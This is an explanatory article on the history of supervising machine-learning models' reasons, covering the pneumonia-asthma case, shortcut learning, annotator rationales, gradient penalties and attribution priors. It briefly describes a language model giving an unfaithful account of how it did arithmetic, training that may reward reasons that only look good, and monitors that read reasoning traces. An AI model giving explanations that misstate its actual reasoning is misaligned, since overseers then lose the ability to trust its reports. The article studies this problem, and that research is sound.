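# How the supervision of models' reasons developed, from saliency constraints to reasoning-trace monitoring

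## What it means to supervise a model's reasons

Reason-level supervision means judging, correcting or rewarding the reasons behind a machine-learning model's answer, either in addition to the answer or instead of it. In ordinary supervision, developers compare the model's output with the correct output and adjust the model where the two differ. Since 2007, researchers have repeatedly tried to supervise the reasons as well. Some have asked people to highlight the words that justify a label, and others read the text that a language model writes before it answers. They do this because a model can be accurate for a reason that fails once people rely on the model, as in a well-known example from medicine.

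### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose inner workings nobody could read. A less accurate program produced plain if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

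This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using a model that treated their low death rate as a sign of low risk could have led hospitals to send them home. This explanation is the doctors' reconstruction, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) qualifies it with "probably". It adds that asthmatics may also notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor earlier.

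None of this was visible in the accuracy figures. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor; random guessing gets 0.5.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks. Caruana and colleagues explain that the asthma problem was fixable, for instance by retraining without the asthmatics, but nobody could tell what else a network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death.

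Two decades later they went back to the data with a model that people could inspect. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where y is the outcome, g converts its predicted probability into a risk score, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, adds to the score or takes away from it. The last sum covers a few pairs of features. A doctor can look at every curve separately. The asthma pattern was there again. So were two that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these patients (0.857 against 0.843), and an expert could repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it by hand.

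Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, reject the usual lesson drawn from this and argue that the model worked correctly. It estimated how likely a patient is to survive with ordinary hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive without it. On this view, changing the asthma weight by hand leaves the underlying mismatch in place. The original researchers, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), had acknowledged this gap in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They warned that their data covered only hospital inpatients, so any model trained on it had to assume that patients who did well in hospital would do no worse at home.

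*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that that assumption was false and describes a similar error that can arise with a New Zealand model of heart disease. The model estimates one woman's five-year risk at 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. This difference is not a reason for her to stop taking it, because people who take the drugs probably had worse blood pressure to begin with.

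Lasko and colleagues are right about the problem, and it limits what correcting a model's reasons can do. Editing the asthma term cannot supply the missing data on asthmatics treated at home. But a readable rule revealed the mismatch, as Lasko and colleagues acknowledge. The case also shows that whether a reason is good or bad depends on what the model is used for. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to keep the asthma pattern, since it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate.

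### Why labels leave the reason open

A developer who trains a model on labels starts with a table of examples. Each example has features (such as age, heart rate, and whether the patient has asthma) and a label (died or survived). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. It makes a prediction for each example, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the training procedure changes the numbers to reduce the loss. The developer then checks the model on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training. In the pneumonia study, the training set had 9,847 patients and the test set had 4,352, with 46 features per patient.

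Nothing in the training specifies why a patient died, so the model uses whatever features reduce the loss. Some of these are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they had judged cancerous. A model meant to help with diagnosis has to classify lesions that nobody has marked yet. Asthma is a subtler case, because it would have kept predicting survival as long as hospitals treated asthmatics as they always had, and would have stopped once doctors acted on the prediction.

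The test set doesn't reveal this because its examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the spurious feature works there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the problem, based on shape, the number of white pixels or position. All three also work on new pictures made in the same way. People go by shape, but a simple neural network went by position. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, it did no better than guessing.

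Let R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] be the average loss ℓ of a rule f on examples X with labels Y, drawn from the same source as the training data. Ordinary training and testing judge a rule only by estimates of R(f). If two rules have the same R, no amount of such testing can tell them apart, and which one the developer gets depends on accidents of the training procedure.

Something close to this happened with the pneumonia patients. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to the same data. The models used different sets of variables. Yet when each model picked out a given share of patients as likely survivors, from 10% to 60%, the error rates were all within 1% of one another.

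Human teachers get around the difficulty by explaining. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) retells a parable about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing out examples from a motorway bridge. All the sports cars they see are red, so the boy later calls an old red Beetle a sports car. The father could have cleared this up with one sentence of explanation, and reason-level supervision is an attempt to give models the equivalent.

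Correcting a model's reasons can lower its score on the ordinary test, depending on the case. With the stars and moons, a model that goes by shape scores just as well, so steering it towards shape does no harm to the score. D'Amour and colleagues class the pneumonia data among the cases where the most accurate predictor has to use the bad pattern. Removing the asthma pattern should slightly lower the score on hospital patients, even though it makes the model safer to use for admissions. Because a method for correcting reasons can score worse on the usual test when it has worked, a fair trial needs test data in which the spurious feature no longer helps.

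### Faithful and plausible explanations

People need to see a model's reasons before they can correct them. If the model is a list of rules, they can read the rules directly. With a neural network, somebody has to produce an explanation, meaning any human-readable account of why the model gave its output, such as a heat map, some highlighted words, or a paragraph of text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

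An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. The asthma rule was faithful to the program that produced it but thoroughly implausible. That combination made it useful, because what startled the doctors was true of the model.

The opposite combination, a convincing explanation that doesn't match the model's computation, is the dangerous one. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, traced how one version of it adds 36 and 59. One calculation estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A teacher would accept that explanation, but it doesn't describe the calculation the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to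 explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and had to learn to do arithmetic separately. The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the comparison holds only for the part the researchers could observe.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. They give the example of a judge who consults a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasons. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation loses something by simplifying, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for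 a given model, task or input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still uses the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness, and still describes faithfulness as something that researchers test through indirect measures whose results vary between tasks and models.

### Three questions to ask of any method

A method can supervise the input features that sway a model's output, the words that someone has highlighted, the steps of a solution, or the thoughts that a language model writes down on the way to its answer. Some of these are closer to the model's computation than others. How strongly an output reacts to a feature is a mathematical property of the model, while a written account is another output and can differ from the process that produced the answer, as in the example of adding 36 and 59.

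The person judging a model's reasons can be a specialist, a paid annotator or an ordinary user, and another model can also do the judging. The judge's knowledge limits what the method can catch. The doctors on the pneumonia project could explain the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. But they never judged the chest-pain pattern, because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it.

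The last question is whether the judgement is used in training or somebody only reads the reasons. A penalty on a classifier for using the wrong features is part of training, while a monitor that scans a language model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can work without changing the model. The boundary is slightly blurred because a person can also edit a model directly, as Caruana and colleagues did with the asthma term. The distinction still matters because training on a judgement pushes the model towards whatever the judge approves of, which may be reasons that only look good.

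### The assumption behind training on explanations

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the case for letting the judgement in. If explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, they reason, then forcing the explanations to agree with expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. (They cite the pneumonia model as motivation, though they describe it as predicting readmission to hospital. It predicted death.)

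Supervising a model's explanations can be relied on to change its reasoning only if the explanations are faithful to that reasoning. Ross and colleagues define an explanation as something that provides reliable information about a model's decision rules, which already requires much of that faithfulness. But if an explanation is any account that a person can read, supervising it can leave the reasoning unchanged. Suppose a trainer rewarded Claude for explaining addition by carrying the 1. Claude already gives that explanation, so it would collect the full reward without changing how it adds.

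The argument also depends on a second, unstated condition, which is that the explanation must remain faithful while training puts pressure on it. An explanation that reflected the model well before training may stop doing so if training can satisfy the judge by changing only the explanation. How much this happens has to be measured, and it may differ between heat maps and written reasoning.

### Timeline

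*Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of this work in language processing to 2007. Later entries include work on mathematics and on monitoring language models.

- 2007: Omar Zaidan and colleagues train a text classifier on passages that annotators have highlighted as reasons for a label.
- 2015: Caruana and colleagues publish the pneumonia case. Todd Kulesza and colleagues set out principles for "explanatory debugging", in which users correct a classifier through the explanations it displays.
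- 2017: Ross and colleagues penalise neural networks for relying on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Wang Ling and colleagues release a set of algebra problems with written solutions.
- 2019: Nazneen Rajani and colleagues train a language model on human explanations of commonsense answers.
- 2020: Jay DeYoung and colleagues gather language datasets with human rationales into a shared benchmark, ERASER.
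- 2022: Google researchers introduce chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. DeepMind researchers compare feedback on solution steps with feedback on final answers.
- 2023: OpenAI releases a large collection of human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions.
- 2025: OpenAI researchers use one language model to read another's reasoning traces and flag misbehaviour.

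## Highlighted words as extra training data

Highlighting entered language processing as a way to train programs on fewer labelled examples. A film review contains hundreds of words, and its label, positive or negative, doesn't show which of them led to it. A program has to work this out by comparing many reviews, all of which someone has to label. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that annotators, who are reading the reviews anyway, also highlight "rationales", the passages that support each label.

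The proposal grew out of work on labelled features. Hema Raghavan and colleagues had asked people to pick out relevant words, and in one version of their method, highlighting a word in any document made it count ten times as much in every document. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, objected that a word's value often depends on its context. They added that labelled features are tied to one program's feature set, whereas anyone can reuse highlighted passages with a different program. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, list a still earlier paper by Godbole and colleagues (2004), but neither of the Zaidan papers cites it.

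### The contrast constraint

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), which in this simple form gives every word a weight. Let x be a vector recording which words a review contains, w the weights, and y the label, +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The score w · x is then the sum of the weights of the words present. Ordinary training looks for small weights that satisfy

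y(w · x) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

for each review i. The slack ξᵢ is zero if the review lands on the correct side with room to spare, and grows as it falls short.

The highlights add a second kind of constraint. For each highlighted passage, the program copies the review and deletes that passage. If v is the vector for this contrast document, the classifier should be less confident about v than about x, because v lacks some of the evidence:

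y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ).

Here j numbers the passages in review i, and μ is the drop in confidence that the trainer wants. The contrast document can keep its label, since a review with eight admiring passages is still positive after losing one. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + C_contrast Σ ξᵢⱼ,

where C is the price of missing the labels and C_contrast the price of ignoring the highlights.

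Take the positive review "wonderful Pixar film", and suppose that most reviews of Pixar films in the training data are positive. Training on labels has produced weights of 0.2 for "wonderful", 0.9 for "Pixar" and 0 for "film". The score is 1.1, which satisfies the ordinary constraint. An annotator now highlights "wonderful". The contrast document, "Pixar film", scores 0.9, so the drop is only 0.2, and with μ = 0.5 the new constraint fails. Changing the weights to 0.6, 0.5 and 0 repairs this. The full review still scores 1.1, but the contrast document now scores 0.5. Since both sets of weights give the review the same score, its label could not have decided between them. (The example leaves out the scaling of the vectors and a constant term in the score.)

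However, the constraint sets a minimum for the highlighted words but no maximum for the rest. Weights of 0.6, 0.9 and 0 also satisfy it, so a classifier can learn the annotator's reason and still rely on the studio's name. Only the general preference for small weights discourages this. The penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced ten years later instead limits how much the model uses features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant.

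### Accuracy on film reviews

The experiments used a standard collection of 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One of the researchers highlighted passages in 1,800 reviews, on average between eight and nine in each, and the team kept the other 200 for testing. With 1,600 training reviews, the ordinary SVM classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly and the SVM with contrast constraints 92.2%. The difference is about seven of the 200 test reviews, or a third of the ordinary SVM's errors. Highlights on only half of the training reviews gave most of this improvement, with 91.7% classified correctly.

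The classifier needed more than the highlighted passages. An ordinary SVM did much worse when Zaidan and colleagues deleted those passages from the training reviews, and worse still when they trained it on the passages alone.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the human reasons. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, kept the constraint but replaced the annotator with a program that finds opinionated phrases. The program highlighted sentences that contained such phrases and agreed with the review's label. Accuracy was 91.8%, against 91.6% with the human highlights and 88.6% with none. Highlighting a random quarter of the sentences in each review gave 90.0%, nearly half of the improvement.

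Random sentences seem to help because the difference x − v contains only words from the deleted passage, so the contrast constraint treats that passage as a short review with the same label as the full one. A random sentence from a positive review is still an example of positive writing, though a noisy one. The human highlights did significantly better than random ones, so the choice of passage mattered too. But a rise in accuracy alone is poor evidence that a classifier has adopted a person's reasons.

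### The cost of highlighting

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators, who each labelled 50 reviews without highlighting and another 50 with it. For text of the same length, highlighting multiplied the time by about 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5. The researchers summarised this as roughly twice the time for everyone except the last annotator, who had been by far the fastest without highlighting. Hartmann and Sonntag's survey reports the doubling but omits the exception.

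The difference affects whether highlighting is worth the annotators' time. With 800 training reviews, half of them highlighted, the SVM reached 89.2%, slightly better than with 1,600 reviews and no highlights. If highlighting doubles the time per review, those 800 reviews take as long to annotate as 1,200 plain ones, which saves time. If it multiplies the time by 4.5, as it did for the last annotator, they take as long as 2,200, and it would probably be quicker to label more reviews without highlights.

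A lighter task can add much less time. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and paste in two or three supporting sentences. Workers who had done at least 20 of these tasks averaged 29 seconds per task, compared with 27 without the excerpt. Asking for an excerpt also made the relevance judgements more accurate, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when measuring accuracy. They had expected people to take more care over an answer they had to justify.

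### Modelling the annotator

Annotators highlight in different ways. In the timing study one person marked about five passages per review and another more than eleven. Two of them even marked some of the same words for opposite verdicts, as with "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Zaidan and Eisner therefore treated highlighting as a noisy signal of what the annotator considered important. They chose two sets of numbers, θ and φ, to maximise

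∏ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) · p_φ(rᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ),

together with a term that keeps the numbers small. The first factor is an ordinary classifier with word weights θ. The second predicts the highlights rᵢ, where φ describes the annotator's habits, such as how long the passages tend to be and whether they stop at punctuation. Because the second factor also depends on θ, training can change the word weights to make the highlights more probable. In one fitted model, the word "succeeds" had a weight of 0.13, which made its odds of being inside a highlight in a positive review seven times those of a word with zero weight.

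Training starts with the labels alone. The program then alternates between fitting φ with θ fixed and refitting θ with φ fixed until the values converge.

Zaidan and Eisner took two precautions against problems that also arose in later work on training with explanations. First, they did not let φ record that particular words, such as "great", tend to be highlighted. Doing so would have improved the program's predictions of the highlights, but the program could then have accounted for them without changing the classifier. Second, they had to reduce the influence of the highlights. A hundred reviews supply a hundred labels but about 74,000 words, each either inside or outside a highlight, and in early experiments the program got better at predicting highlights while its classifications got noticeably worse. They therefore multiplied the highlight term by a factor typically between 1/300 and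 1/50.

With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, this method raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points over its baseline, while contrast constraints added 1 to 3 points over theirs. The first method worked best when φ came from the same person as the highlights. With another person's φ, the gain usually shrank, and in a few cases it disappeared.

### From text to images

Zaidan and Eisner doubted that contrast examples would work for pictures, because no pixel colour stands for "nothing here". In 2011, Donahue and Grauman's *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition* avoided this problem by describing each picture as a collection of small visual patterns. Annotators outlined the region that had most influenced their label, and the program made a contrast example by leaving that region's patterns out of the description, so it didn't have to paint over any pixels. The rest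 of the method was Zaidan's constraint.

Using outlines from 545 crowd workers, this method beat the best of three alternatives on 13 of 15 kinds of scene, and the gain was statistically significant for 11. Most gains were small. Mean average precision, which measures how well a program ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones and has a maximum of 1, rose the most for kitchens, from 0.120 to 0.140. For tall buildings, it rose by 0.0001.

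A harder task was to predict whether users of a rating website had found the person in a photograph attractive. For photographs of men, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.0% when the researchers drew the outlines themselves, but did not change when crowd workers drew them. Donahue and Grauman suggest that one annotator's taste is more consistent and so easier to learn. For photographs of women, accuracy rose by about one point or less, and with smaller training sets the outlines slightly reduced it.

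They also let annotators give reasons that weren't tied to a particular place in the picture. An annotator could choose from a list of attributes such as "smiling" or "receding hairline", and the program made the contrast example by lowering the picture's score on those attributes. On photographs of public figures, choosing attributes for each picture raised accuracy for men from 59.0% to 62.4% and left it roughly unchanged for women.

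### Reasons went in, but only labels came out

None of these methods produced explanations for their predictions. Given a new review, the SVM output only "positive" or "negative", so a user could not see whether it had relied on the kind of words that annotators had marked. Gurrapu and colleagues note that explaining the model was not the main aim of the 2007 work. Zaidan and Eisner's program could predict where a person would highlight, but these predictions described the annotator's behavior rather than the program's own reasons, and the pair dropped that part of the program after training.

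The SVM's word weights were readable, so the researchers could have calculated how much of each score came from the highlighted words. They instead reported accuracy on test reviews from the same collection as the training reviews. As in the stars and moons example, such a test cannot reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature such as the studio's name.

### Neural text classifiers

The idea reached neural networks with Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. Their network first learns from the highlights to estimate, for every sentence, the probability that it is a reason for a positive label (p_pos) or for a negative one (p_neg). It then represents the whole document as a weighted sum of its sentences,

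x_doc = Σⱼ xⱼ · max(p_pos,ⱼ, p_neg,ⱼ),

where xⱼ is a vector representing sentence j, and classifies the document from x_doc. Sentences that look like reasons count for more, and plot summary counts for less.

On the film reviews, this method reached 90.4% accuracy, against 88.9% for Zaidan's SVM in the same test and 86.7% for a similar network that learned the sentence weights from document labels alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried four medical tasks, in which the network read a clinical trial report and judged, for example, whether the researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. The reports were about 300 sentences long and had, on average, fewer than one highlighted sentence each. Across all five tasks, the highlights added between 2.2 and 6.3 percentage points over the network that learned its own weights.

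This network can also display the sentences with the largest weights as reasons for its decision. Zhang and colleagues describe these as the sentences that most influenced the decision "by construction", but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Each sentence adds its weight multiplied by u · xⱼ to the score for a label, where u holds the final layer's weights for that label. A sentence with a large weight adds almost nothing if u · xⱼ is close to zero, so a faithful account of the decision would also need to include u · xⱼ.

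In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) observed that nobody had connected learning from rationales with research on explaining models to people. They showed crowd workers 166 reviews that two networks, one of them trained on human highlights, had both classified correctly. Each network's top three sentences were highlighted. The workers preferred the sentences from the network trained on human highlights for 43% of the reviews and those from the other network for 20%, and rated the rest equal. This measures plausibility, because the workers judged how well the sentences supported the label and could not know how the network had used them.

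Strout and colleagues noticed a different pattern in reviews that both networks got wrong, though they had too few cases to be sure of it. The network trained on highlights tended to display sentences that supported its mistake, while the other displayed more sentences that pointed to the correct answer. The researchers left open whether users are better served by the strongest evidence for the model's decision or by evidence that casts doubt on it.

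## Penalising a classifier for using the wrong features

Highlighting leaves a classifier free to use unmarked words as well, so in 2017 Ross and colleagues instead had an annotator mark the features that should not matter. Training then penalised a neural network for reacting to those features.

The penalty applies to the input gradient, which explains the network's behaviour by measuring how fast the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. An image has one such number for every pixel, and drawing the large ones as bright spots gives a saliency map. Input gradients are quick to compute, which matters because training needs a new explanation of every example each time the network changes. LIME, a popular alternative, explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. On small images of digits, LIME took about 1.5 seconds per explanation,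 while the input gradient took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

### The mask and the three-part loss

The annotations form a table, A, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The entry A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. An annotator can therefore mark the corner of one picture and leave the same corner unmarked in another, and examples that nobody has annotated simply have rows of zeros. Training minimises

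L = Σₙ Σₖ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n, ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to that class, and the θᵢ are the network's adjustable numbers. Ross and colleagues label the first part "right answers". It is the ordinary loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The second part, "right reasons", sums the squared gradients of the log probabilities with respect to the features that the annotator marked. The last part keeps the θᵢ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third parts.

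Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to the simpler option of deleting the marked features, because people make mistakes when marking features and the data can outweigh a penalty. If every entry of A is 1, the penalty shrinks all the gradients and requires no human knowledge of which features matter. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had shown in 1992 that shrinking the gradients this way can make a network more accurate on new data.

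### A worked example

Suppose a logistic classifier uses two features of a film review, whether it contains "wonderful" and whether it contains "Pixar" (1 for yes, 0 for no). It adds the weights of the words present to a constant of −1.3 and converts the total z into the probability that the review is positive, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An annotator has marked "Pixar" as irrelevant.

With two classes, the penalty uses the derivative of log p + log(1 − p). For a feature with weight w, the first logarithm contributes (1 − p)w and the second −pw, so the penalised term is

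((1 − 2p)w)².

In a positive review that contains both words, a weight of 0.5 for "wonderful" and 3 for "Pixar" gives a total of 2.2 and a p of 0.9. Swapping the two weights leaves the total and p unchanged, so the "right answers" part of the loss is the same, as is the sum of the squared weights. Only the middle part differs. The penalised term for "Pixar" is (−0.8 × 3)² = 5.76 before the swap and (−0.8 × 0.5)² = 0.16 after it, so training now favours the swapped weights.

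Oddly, the term is zero when p = 0.5, whatever the weight, so a review that leaves the classifier undecided adds nothing to the penalty. The pressure to reduce the weight comes from confident predictions. This does little harm in a logistic classifier, because the same weights apply to every review.

A more serious limitation appears in neural networks, where a feature has no single weight and the gradient describes only what happens very close to the training example. For example, a network might add 6 × min(x, 0.5) to its score for the digit 7, where x is the brightness of a grey patch, from 0 to 1. The score rises until the patch is half bright and then stays level, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero for a fully bright patch. Yet painting the patch black would lower the score by 3 points. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can vanish in this way when a prediction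 is confident, although they also call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model". The two statements are compatible because the gradient is exact for tiny changes to the input but unreliable for large ones.

### Why the penalty shrinks gradients, and by how much

Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on irrelevant features rather than rewarding them on relevant ones, because a relevant feature often should have a small gradient. If an image clearly shows a 7, slightly brightening one of its strokes should barely change the classifier's output. It is also hard to know in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

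Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples held back from training. If those examples contain the same spurious feature, this procedure will favour little or no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" parts are about the same size. In their tests, accuracy on data without the flaw also peaked at this point, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a far larger λ₁, the labels had little influence and the network did no better than guessing. They used λ₁ = 1,000 for most of their experiments.

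### Tests in which the misleading feature stops working

Unlike the researchers who had worked with highlighted text, Ross and colleagues built test sets in which the spurious feature no longer helps. Their Decoy MNIST adds a small grey patch to a randomly chosen corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images the patch's shade depends on the digit (255 − 25y for digit y), and in the test images it is random. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty and a mask covering the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

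A second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joins four measurements of flowers to 30 measurements of tumours, so that either set helps predict the label. The network got 92% of test cases right, but only 81% once the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with a penalty on those four features, it did almost equally well with and without them.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the Decoy MNIST test with their own network. The penalty raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as the network scored without any patches. They also tried the opposite strategy, a method called HINT that rewards a network for attending to the right region, and it worked nearly as well on the digits. But on pictures of clothing with the same kind of patch, HINT left accuracy at 58%, while the penalty brought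 it to 89%. A network that attends to the right region can still rely on the patch, which is a further argument for penalising.

These results are strong, but they come from problems made to suit the method. The researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark. Ross and colleagues concede that masks are hard to specify when individual features, such as pixels, mean nothing to the annotator.

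The number of masks needed depends on how training uses them. Ross and colleagues made a set of 5 × 5 colour images that a network could classify by checking either whether the four corners were all the same colour or whether the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising its use of the corners made it switch to the other rule, but only with about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. 50 annotated images were enough when every training batch included some of them. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough on Decoy MNIST.

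A good mask can also take the place of many labelled examples. On the same colour images, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 with a mask over everything except the corners.

### Finding other rules without a mask

Often nobody knows which features are misleading, so Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation". The method trains a network normally, marks the features with the largest gradients (in most experiments, at least 67% of the largest one), and trains a new network with a penalty on the gradients of the marked features. It then marks the features with the largest gradients in the new network as well, and repeats the process until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks after examining them.

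On the colour images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance because no rule was left. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered normal accuracy, though some later ones went back to the patches. The procedure only produces candidate rules, and somebody who knows the subject still has to recognise the right one.

It can also miss candidates. In a thesis the following year, Ross described a dataset with two features, x and y, which are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature is enough to tell the classes apart. But the first network tends to use the two together, so both get large gradients and the mask covers them both. The next network then has nothing different to learn. Ross's remedy was to train all the networks at the same time.

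### Penalising groups of features

A gradient penalty treats each feature separately, which is a problem when the misleading property is spread over the whole object. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits the network's score into β + γ, where β is the contribution of a chosen group of features and γ is everything else. The network computes both parts layer by layer as it makes its prediction. The trainer supplies a target for β, usually zero, and the penalty is the distance between the two.

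Rieger and colleagues tested their method on a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are inverted at test time. They penalised the contributions of individual pixels but not of groups, because a single pixel reveals only colour, while shape depends on many pixels together. Test accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for both an ordinary network and one trained with Ross's gradient penalty. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had partly stopped relying on colour. On Decoy MNIST, where the misleading feature has a fixed place, Ross's penalty did slightly better (99.0% against 97.2%).

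They also tested their penalty on a flaw in a real dataset. In a large public collection of skin photographs, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers do. A program found the patches by their difference in colour from skin, and the penalty pushed their contribution to the classifier's output towards zero. On test photographs without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data, which requires no new method, gave 0.88. Ross's penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but this is weak evidence against it because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and do little tuning. When Friedrich and colleagues later tried six methods on skin photographs from the same source, none improved test accuracy.

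In another experiment, Rieger and colleagues used the penalty to make a network pay more attention to a feature, rather than less. The task was to predict from the records of American defendants who would commit another crime. An ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network, the obvious fix, barely helped (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When the penalty was used to increase the network's attention to race, the figures fell to 39% and 20%.

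Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, but they still call the trainer's targets "ground-truth" explanations. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), a later review of the method, more accurately calls them "prior knowledge".

### Penalising patterns in an explanation

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, changed both the explanation and what training demands of it. Their explanation, called expected gradients, deals with the vanishing gradient in the grey-patch example. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the input x, it averages over points on the way to x from other training examples x′:

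φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where f is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. If x is the image with the fully bright patch and x′ is the same image with the patch blacked out, the gradient is 6 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 3, which is exactly what the patch adds to the score. Over all features, the φᵢ sum to the difference between the output for x and the average output. One random pair of x′ and α per training step turned out to be enough, so the method is affordable. (Rieger and colleagues had reported that it was too slow to run on the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues reran the comparison and found it faster than contextual decomposition when the whole network was being trained.)

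Their other change was to penalise patterns in the explanation, using an "attribution prior", instead of specifying which features matter. One version penalises differences in importance between neighbouring pixels, and another penalises spreading importance across many features. A third, for predicting how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, uses a published map of gene interactions to penalise differences in importance between genes that interact in the body.

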